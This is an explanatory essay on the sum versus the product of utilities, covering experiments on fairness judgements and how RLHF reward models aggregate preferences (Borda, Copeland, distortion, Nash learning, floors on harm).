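| One | 101 | 101 | 1 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Two | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |
| Three | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |

The sum rule chooses the first proposal, which gives 101, 101 and 1, and the product rule chooses the second, which gives everyone 51. If 1, 51 and 101 are the only numbers available, this is the only pair of proposals that the two rules rank in opposite orders.

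Some participants saw only the numbers, while others also saw charts. The area chart showed each group's gain as a bar, so the total area of a proposal's bars represented the sum of the gains. The volume chart showed each proposal as a box whose length, width and height were the three groups' gains, so its volume represented their product. Each version had 102 participants, who judged four cases each.

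| Charts shown | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose neither | Chose the shared option when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 of 216 | 37 of 216 | 63 of 216 | 56 of 132 |
| Area | 165 of 216 | 26 of 216 | 25 of 216 | 97 of 132 |
| Volume | 145 of 216 | 38 of 216 | 33 of 216 | 85 of 132 |
| Both | 158 of 216 | 24 of 216 | 34 of 216 | 100 of 132 |

The product's option was the most popular in every version. The charts don't seem to have pushed people towards the rule they depicted, since the option's share was highest with area charts, which depict the sum.

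The last column is a check on whether people understood the task. With charts, between 64% and 76% of answers matched the option that both rules recommend. Without charts, only 42% did, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. People who saw only numbers chose the product's option more often when the rules disagreed (54%) than when they agreed (42%). People applying the product would not be expected to do this, and some may have chosen 51, 51 and 51 because the numbers are equal. Participants also favoured the product in a second set of cases, which is a better test because the gains were drawn at random from 1 to 101 and rarely included an equal split.

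Moore and colleagues also gave the cases to language models, of which GPT-4 performed best. When it had no description of either rule, it chose the option with the highest product of utilities in 63 of 72 answers and never chose the one with the highest sum. But when both rules favored the same option, GPT-4 chose it only 16 times in 40, which is not reliably better than guessing.

### How often do the rules disagree?

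The two rules disagreed in 17% of the cases with random gains but in only 0.8% of those limited to 1, 51 and 101. To see roughly how often this happens outside an experiment, Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing data sets. The rules disagreed in 0.7% of comparisons from the Moral Machine, a worldwide survey about whom a self-driving car should save, and in 1% of those from NLPositionality, in which people from different demographic groups judge everyday behaviour.

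They report 15% for the Value Kaleidoscope, which lists values for and against an action. But the counts printed beside that figure are 1,521 out of 98,694, or 1.5%, so one of the numbers must be wrong. They describe all these figures as rough estimates, because the rate of disagreement varies greatly with the form of the numbers. None of the data sets was designed for this purpose, so they also had to decide what to treat as a group and what to treat as its utility.

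### What else could explain the answers?

Participants may have cared mainly about the worst-off group. When the gains can only be 1, 51 or 101, the product ranks all possible proposals in the same order as leximin, which refines the minimum rule by breaking ties with the next worst-off group, so the main cases can't distinguish the product from leximin. Moore and colleagues report a strong preference for the product over the minimum, but in the main set these rules disagree only when the minimum produces a tie. They can conflict directly in the cases with random gains. For example, the product favours gains of 101, 101 and 40 over 50 for everyone, while the minimum favours 50 for everyone.

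They also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality. It scores a proposal by

(1 − α) × average gain − α × average gap between two groups,

where α runs from 0 (the plain sum) to 1 (only the gaps count). Whenever this rule and the product disagreed, participants preferred the product's option. But with α at 0.2 or 0.3, the two rules made the same choice in every case tested, so the answers support both equally. At α = 0.3, for example, 51 for everyone scores 35.7, while 101, 101 and 1 scores 27.4. The power means from the earlier section tell a similar story, since any p below about 0.53 favours the equal proposal.

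Someone who believes in adding utilities could still choose the equal proposal, because the gains were measured in days, minutes, dollars and years, not in utility. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of the days they save, the utilities add up to 21.4 under the equal proposal and 21.1 under the uneven one. To show that people reject the sum of utilities, an experiment would first have to measure how much people value each gain.

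Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked a nationally representative sample of 300 people in the UK to judge uncertain levels of life satisfaction for themselves and for others. Most people were averse to risk in their own lives, but they were more averse to inequality across society. If people wanted equality only because extra satisfaction matters less to those who already have a lot, the two aversions should be equally strong. The difference is some evidence that people dislike inequality itself, though it doesn't show that they prefer the product of utilities to other rules that favor equality.

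The product also depends on where zero is set, and the health study set it by describing every outcome as a gain. Suppose the gains are years of life and everyone would otherwise live another 40 years. The uneven proposal then gives the groups 141, 141 and 41 years, and the equal one gives them 91 each. The product of these totals is larger for the uneven proposal, at about 815,000 compared with 754,000. (A gain of 101 years is implausible, but some participants were asked to consider it.) So the answers can at most support multiplying gains, and they provide little evidence about multiplying people's total lifespans.

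The word "compromise" probably affects the answers too. Moore and colleagues told the language models that several parties might have to accept a slightly worse outcome to balance the group's desires. Someone could think that the department should adopt the uneven proposal and still call the equal one the better compromise. Asking which proposal the department should adopt would test whether the wording makes a difference.

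The participants were also an unusual group. They all lived in the United States and did paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and only 646 of the 3,239 people who took the chart-reading test passed it. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that people in other countries may have different preferences.

Because the product of people's gains comes from Nash's theory of bargaining, Moore and colleagues interpret the results as support for contractualism, the view that we should decide by looking for what everyone could agree to. But the participants were outsiders, and nobody in the story could refuse a deal. A planner who adds up the logarithms of people's gains would make the same choices without considering agreement. Moore and colleagues don't claim that people multiply in their heads, and they leave open how people reach their answers.

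### Earlier experiments with bargaining and money

Moore and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of how people respond to both rules. In that study, Binmore and co-authors compared several rules and found it harder to push people towards the option with the largest sum of utilities. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) describes bargaining experiments by Herreiner and Puppe, in which a combination of reducing inequality and using the goods efficiently explained people's choices better than avoiding envy did. Neither result shows that people were trying to maximize the product of utilities.

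Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, wanted to know whether groups would side with Harsanyi or Rawls. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which repeats the experiment with AI agents, describes how it worked. There were 34 groups of five students, and each group discussed four principles for distributing income:

- make the lowest income as high as possible;
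- make the average income as high as possible;
- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum;
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between incomes.

The students first ranked the principles individually and did four practice rounds for money. Each group then chose a principle without knowing which set of incomes it would apply to, and the choice determined their pay. The groups were able to agree, and by far the most popular principle was the highest average with a guaranteed minimum.

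That principle differs from both the sum and the minimum, but it can select the same option as the product. If we apply it to utilities in our nine-person example, a guarantee of 2 or 3 rules out W and X and then selects Y, as the product does. A guarantee of 4 selects Z. In the health study, any guarantee above 1 and up to 51 selects the equal proposal. As before, though, someone can reject the highest average income without rejecting the highest average utility.

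Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, provide a sharper test, although the product was not one of the rules they studied. They asked economics students in Berlin to choose between three ways of paying three people. The students knew that they would be assigned a role at random afterwards, and that only the choice of whoever became person 2 would count. In three versions, with 30 students each, the sum, the product and the minimum of the payments each favour a different option. The table gives the payments in German marks to persons 1, 2 and 3, with the number of students who chose each option:

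| Person 2 receives | Largest sum | Largest product | Largest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, version 1 | 21, 12, 3 (12 students) | 17, 12, 4 (5 students) | 13, 12, 5 (13 students) |
| 9 | 21, 9, 3 (12 students) | 17, 9, 4 (7 students) | 13, 9, 5 (11 students) |
| 12, version 2 | 11, 12, 2 (8 students) | 8, 12, 3 (6 students) | 5, 12, 4 (16 students) |

Of the 90 students, 40 chose the option with the largest minimum, 32 the largest sum and 18 the largest product. This is evidence against the idea that people generally favour the product, but it is not decisive. The products are often close (756, 816 and 780 in the first row), and students who thought of the payments as additions to money they already had would have been measuring from a different zero, which changes the products.

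Engelmann and Strobel conclude that concern for the total, concern for the worst-off and self-interest explain most of the choices. They estimate that an extra mark for the lowest-paid person raised the odds of a student choosing an option by 49%, and an extra mark in the total raised them by 23%. The same priorities would explain the health study, where moving from the uneven proposal to the equal one lowers the total by 50 and raises the lowest gain by 50. Anyone who gives more weight to the lowest gain than to the total will choose the equal proposal.

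Fehr, Naef and Schmidt object in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* (2005) that these results partly reflect who took part. Economics students learn in their first semester that a larger total is desirable, and Fehr and colleagues found that people from outside economics cared much less about the total. The results may therefore overstate support for the sum, but this doesn't show whether other people would have preferred the product or the minimum.

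### What can intuitions show?

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) argue in *On Dividing Justly* that we should test a theory of justice as we test any other theory, using people's judgements of what is fair as evidence. They propose starting with conditions that a rule ought to meet, finding the rules that meet them, and revising the conditions if those rules conflict with people's considered judgements. Rawls called the end of this process reflective equilibrium. By then we may trust the theory enough to reject some of the judgements, but Yaari and Bar-Hillel thought the study of justice was still far from that point.

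They used this approach in experiments on dividing goods between two people, and the rules they tested included several bargaining rules. One question was which outcome should count as zero when measuring each person's gain. Suppose Ana and Ben have 12 apples and 12 pears to share. Ana wants only apples, and Ben likes both fruits equally. If they would get nothing without an agreement, and we count that as zero, the product rule gives Ana all the apples and Ben all the pears. If they would instead split each fruit equally, and we count that as zero, it gives Ana 9 apples and Ben the other 3 apples and all the pears. Bargaining theory doesn't settle which zero is fair, but people's reactions to the two divisions can help us choose.

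Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought a survey of existing beliefs was not enough, because people's own interests influence their views. They wanted experiments to create conditions in which people reason impartially, and they doubted that a philosopher working alone could predict what a varied group would agree to. These are good reasons to run experiments, but five students who agree on a principle may all be wrong.

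People's judgements can also change when the outcomes stay the same. Telle and Tjøtta (2023), in *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, let people redistribute money between two others. Varying the context of the choice to transfer nothing strongly affected what people did, even though the possible transfers stayed the same. Michaelson (2015), in *Biases in choices about fairness*, found that several biases known from risky decisions also affect choices about fair distribution. If two descriptions of the same outcomes produce opposite judgements, we can't use both as evidence about which outcome is better.

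Some judgements may depend on facts that the rules ignore. Schokkaert and Overlaet (1989), in *Moral Intuitions and Economic Models of Distributive Justice*, asked people how to divide what a group had produced. Respondents saw differences in effort as the main justification for unequal shares. Neither the sum nor the product of utilities takes account of who did the work. Nobody in the health study had earned anything, so its results may not apply to wages.

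Within these limits, the health study undermines many researchers' view that adding up utilities is the obvious, neutral way to combine preferences, because most participants didn't find the answer it gives obvious. Anyone who adopts the sum rule in a case like this will probably have to explain it to the group that gets 1.

People's judgement about a single decision is weaker evidence about a rule that a group will use repeatedly, because the product rule can leave everyone worse off when a group applies it to each decision separately. Suppose the health department faced the same choice three times, with a different group getting 1 from the uneven proposal each time. The product rule would choose the equal proposal every time, giving each group a total of 153, but three uneven proposals would give each group 203. So it would be worth asking people about the whole series as well as the single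 choice.

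## What rule is applied when AI models learn from many people?

Developers of language models also have to combine the preferences of people who disagree. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a numerical reward. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Since everyone's choices go into a single reward, this process amounts to a rule for settling disagreements, even if the developer doesn't think of it as one.

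The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which says that a person prefers answer y to answer z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

and r is the reward. If two answers have equal rewards, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%. Training looks for the rewards that make people's actual choices most likely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared opinion. If 60% of people prefer y, the formula can't distinguish a real split from a mild preference that everyone shares and sometimes misreports.

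### Rewards and Borda scores

If each answer can have any reward, the best-fitting rewards rank the answers by their Borda scores. For the proof, take a single prompt and let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, with ties counting as half. The Borda score of y is the average of P(y, z) over the answers z that people compare it with. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) can't improve the fit, and calculus turns this into the equation

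average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda score of y.

So the share of comparisons y is predicted to win from the rewards equals the share it actually wins. If y has a higher reward than another answer, its predicted share is also higher, because σ(r(y) − r(z)) rises with r(y) for every z. Its Borda score must therefore be higher too. The equation goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

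Suppose our nine people compare four answers, W, X, Y and Z, with every pair coming up equally often:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points | 12 | 11 | 18 | 13 |
| Best-fitting reward | −0.17 | −0.29 | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| Head-to-head wins | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The rewards match each answer's average win rate but not the head-to-head results. They predict that 67% of people prefer Y to W, when only 56% do, and they rank W above X, although people prefer X to W by 5 to 4.

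The final stage of training can magnify small differences in reward. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(β·r), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. β is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker. If our four answers start out equally likely, Y's probability rises from 25% to 40% with β = 1, and to more than 99% with β = 10. Four of the nine people would then almost never see their favourite, W. Borda tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable, which critics say rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

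According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems first take a majority vote on each pair of answers and train only on the results. This data-cleaning step changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head contests they win. In our example this swaps W and X, but it can also change the winner. In the five-voter example we used for the Borda count, Q has the highest Borda score, but three voters rank P first, so P wins both of its contests and is the winner under Copeland's rule.

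### Near-copies and unanimous preferences

The Borda count is sensitive to near-copies, and rewards share this weakness. The problem is bigger here than in elections because a language model easily produces several paraphrases of one answer. Suppose we add three paraphrases of W to the comparisons, and everyone chooses at random between versions of W. Each paraphrase adds an average of 4.5 points to W's score but 5 to X's, because five people prefer X to any version of W. X rises from 11 points to 26 and W from 12 to 25.5, so X now has the higher reward.

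In 2025, Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed weighting each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closest to it. The versions of W then split roughly the weight that W had alone, so adding another paraphrase hardly changes any reward. Their proof assumes that people's preferences change gradually as the distance between answers grows, so the method needs a good measure of distance. Two medical answers that differ only in the position of a decimal point may be close in wording, but the method should not treat them as copies.

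A real reward model must score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features of the text instead of setting each answer's reward independently. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and training sets the weights. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward of this kind can rank an answer below one that everybody likes less. This can't happen when each answer's reward is set independently, because an answer that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda score.

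In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure with an example of one person and three answers. With numbers filled in, the person's utility is half the first feature plus all of the second, and the squares of the reward's two weights must add up to 1.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Person's utility | Best-fitting reward |
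|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The best fit puts a weight of almost 1 on the first feature and about 0.06 on the second. This gives b a higher reward than c, although the person prefers c. Two of the three comparisons involve a, and separating a from the others improves the fit a great deal, while b and c are so similar that getting their order wrong barely worsens it. With several people, the same thing can happen without an explicit limit on the weights. When people disagree about a comparison, large weights fit the losing side's choices very badly, so the disagreement keeps the weights small.

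Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can still occur with more flexible rewards. The reward can be a polynomial of any fixed degree, even with only three people, or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one and suitable limits on its weights. In each proof, they fix the size of the reward model before choosing the difficult example. They don't show that any particular reward model makes this mistake on real data.

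Large groups also rarely agree unanimously about anything. Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned with developers who train on a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and treat each principle as a voter. An answer could then be less helpful and more harmful than another and still get a higher reward. They prove that a weighted-sum reward respects unanimity, under some further assumptions, if the comparisons cover every direction in the space of features evenly and the two answers are the same distance apart in every comparison. In the table, a is seven times as far from b as c is. Real data won't meet these conditions exactly, but developers control which answers people compare, so the choice of comparisons may be easier to fix than the training method.

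### How much welfare can training lose?

Even if rewards follow Borda exactly, they may not favour the answer with the largest sum of utilities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, here the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained model's. They give each person a utility u between 0 and 1 for each answer, and assume that the person prefers y to z with probability

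σ(η · (u(y) − u(z))).

The number η (eta) measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With η = 5, someone chooses that answer 99% of the time when the utilities differ by 1, and 62% when they differ by 0.1.

People's mistakes carry information about how much they care, which a ranking lacks. This is why the bounds don't grow with the number of answers, unlike those for ranked ballots. But the formula assumes the same η for everyone, so someone who chooses more consistently counts as caring more, which is another convention for comparing people.

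The comparisons also give incomplete information about utilities. With η = 5, a utility gap of 1 is ten times as large as a gap of 0.1, but it raises the probability of choosing the preferred answer above one half by only four times as much. Suppose about 2.5% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. Every comparison then comes out at 50–50, so a method that uses one comparison per person cannot identify A, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other answer.

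In general, if each person makes one comparison and there are many answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(η) = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

This is about 2.5 for η = 5 and close to η/2 when η is large. If each person makes several comparisons, a method might pick out A from the pattern of each person's choices. The limit still applies to any method that chooses an answer with probability at most 1/m when that answer loses every head-to-head contest, where m is the number of answers.

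RLHF without the penalty picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most D(η)², which is 6.4 when η = 5, and at least about η when η is large. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, has a distortion of exactly D(η), which is the best possible. Instead of learning a reward, it trains the model towards a maximal lottery, whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other lottery over answers.

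The proof is short. One of the lotteries that a maximal lottery must hold its own against is the lottery with the highest average utility. With η = 5, the amount by which one lottery's win rate against another exceeds one half is at most

1.25 × (its own average utility) − 0.493 × (the other's average utility).

The first number is the steepest slope of the probability curve, and the second is its average slope as the utility gap goes from 0 to 1. A maximal lottery's win rate is at least one half, so this expression can't be negative. The best lottery's average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times the maximal lottery's, which is D(5). The bound for RLHF is the square of D(5) because its proof uses the inequality twice, since Borda compares each answer with a typical answer instead of the best one.

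RLHF can do much worse when the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose η = 10 and 2 people in 10,000 value answer b at 1 and answers a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Answer b wins about 2.5 in 10,000 comparisons against c, and a wins about 2.2. If nearly all the comparisons involve c, b gets a higher reward than a, although a's average utility is 500 times as high. This does no harm if the model can give answer c. But if the starting model almost never gives c and the penalty prevents large changes, training moves the model from a to b. Gölz and colleagues show that the loss in such cases can grow exponentially with η, while Nash learning still guarantees D(η).

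Their example relies on people comparing answers very different from those the starting model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the two sets of answers match. In 2026, Kazusato Oko and colleagues revisited the question in a paper whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

### How many comparisons does the product need?

Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but the product rule ranks the first higher, since for one person from each half the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3. If each person makes one comparison, the votes split evenly. They would also split evenly if everyone were indifferent and chose at random, but then the product rule would rank the answers equally. The votes alone can't distinguish the two cases.

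Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, work out what each number of comparisons reveals under these assumptions:

- A person's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and the squares of each person's weights add up to 1.
- We can find a pair of answers that differ in any combination of features we like.
- We can put questions to as many people as we need.

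One comparison per person is then enough to apply the sum rule. If we ask someone about random pairs of answers, subtract the features of the answer they reject from those of the answer they choose, and average these differences, the result points in the same direction as their weights. Asking many people one question each and averaging in the same way therefore gives the average of their weights, which determines the sum for every answer. The limit on the weights fixes how much each person counts in this average.

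One comparison isn't enough to find out what people disagree about. Suppose people choose between a long, formal answer and a short, informal one, and half choose each. They could be divided over length or over formality. To find out which, we can ask the same people to choose between a long, informal answer and a short, formal one. If they are divided over length, those who chose the long answer before will choose the long one again. If they are divided over formality, those people will switch to the short answer because it is now the formal one.

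Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of people's weights. One question per person is enough if it asks whether they strongly prefer one answer to the other, for almost any definition of "strongly". Once we know the distribution, we can calculate the product, or any other measure of welfare, if all the utilities are positive. Two comparisons only help if we know that the same person made both, and developers typically don't record who made each choice. They could easily fix this by storing an anonymous code for each person.

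The product rule also needs a zero point for each person's utility. No number of comparisons can supply it, because choices between answers reveal only differences in utility. In this model, the zero point comes from the first assumption, which gives an answer with no features a utility of 0. A developer using the product rule would have to justify that zero point or find a better one.

### Putting a limit on harm

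A developer who wants to protect minorities could also maximize the sum while limiting how badly anyone may do. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure each person's welfare by how much better the model's choices are for them than random choices. They then look for the model with the largest total welfare among those that keep everyone above a chosen floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students preferred a principle of the same form, the highest average with a guaranteed minimum.

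In our nine-person example, X has the largest sum but gives each member of group A only 1. If we allow lotteries and set a floor of 2 on everyone's expected utility, the best choice is a 75% chance of X and a 25% chance of Y, which lowers the sum from 56 to 53. The same lottery maximises a weighted sum in which each member of group A counts 1.75 times as much as anyone else. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, a floor works by giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

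Like Ge and colleagues, they assume that utility is a weighted sum of features. All of a model's effects on people's welfare then fit into one list of numbers, its "impact", with one number per feature. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers, so both the total and the floors are easy to handle.

They also apply this idea to ordinary RLHF. If people compare the same kinds of answers in training as the model later chooses between, the model's average effect on everyone is the same as if it picked a random rater for each question and copied that person's choice. This fits with the Borda result, because both follow from the condition that predicted choices must match real ones on average. The results differ because here the model chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the rewards predict, whereas a model trained without a penalty always picks the answer with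 the highest reward.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried several methods on people's real choices about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, trolley problems and language-model answers. In the kidney and food data, people mostly wanted the same things but differed in how strongly they wanted them. They wanted different things in the trolley-problem and language-model data.

The language-model data came from 2,387 people and described each answer by 15 features. The plain sum, RLHF and a random dictatorship each left some people worse off than random choices would have. A floor prevented this, but average welfare fell further as the floor rose. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people. These results rest on preferences that Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated from each person's choices, and 15 features may leave out much of what people care about. Wojtowicz and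 colleagues regard the choice of floor as a question of governance that their method can't answer.

### Preferences or principles?

Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong thing to combine. This view is plausible because a choice between two answers doesn't show why the person made it. One person may choose an answer because it is accurate and another because it is flattering, but training counts both choices equally.

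A developer can instead judge answers by stated principles. Hollender and Kraiczy describe how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, first asked people to compare answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It later wrote a list of principles, known as a constitution, to guide the comparisons. The public can also help choose such principles. In 2024, Saffron Huang and colleagues used public input to align a language model, which they called Collective Constitutional AI.

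But Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution also has to combine people's differing preferences about principles, and that someone must still use discretion when its principles conflict. They also note that people are much better at recognising good behaviour than at describing it, which is a reason to keep asking for comparisons. A developer who asks the public for principles must decide whether to count five versions of a popular principle once or five times, and how much weight to give a principle that only a minority supports, but strongly.
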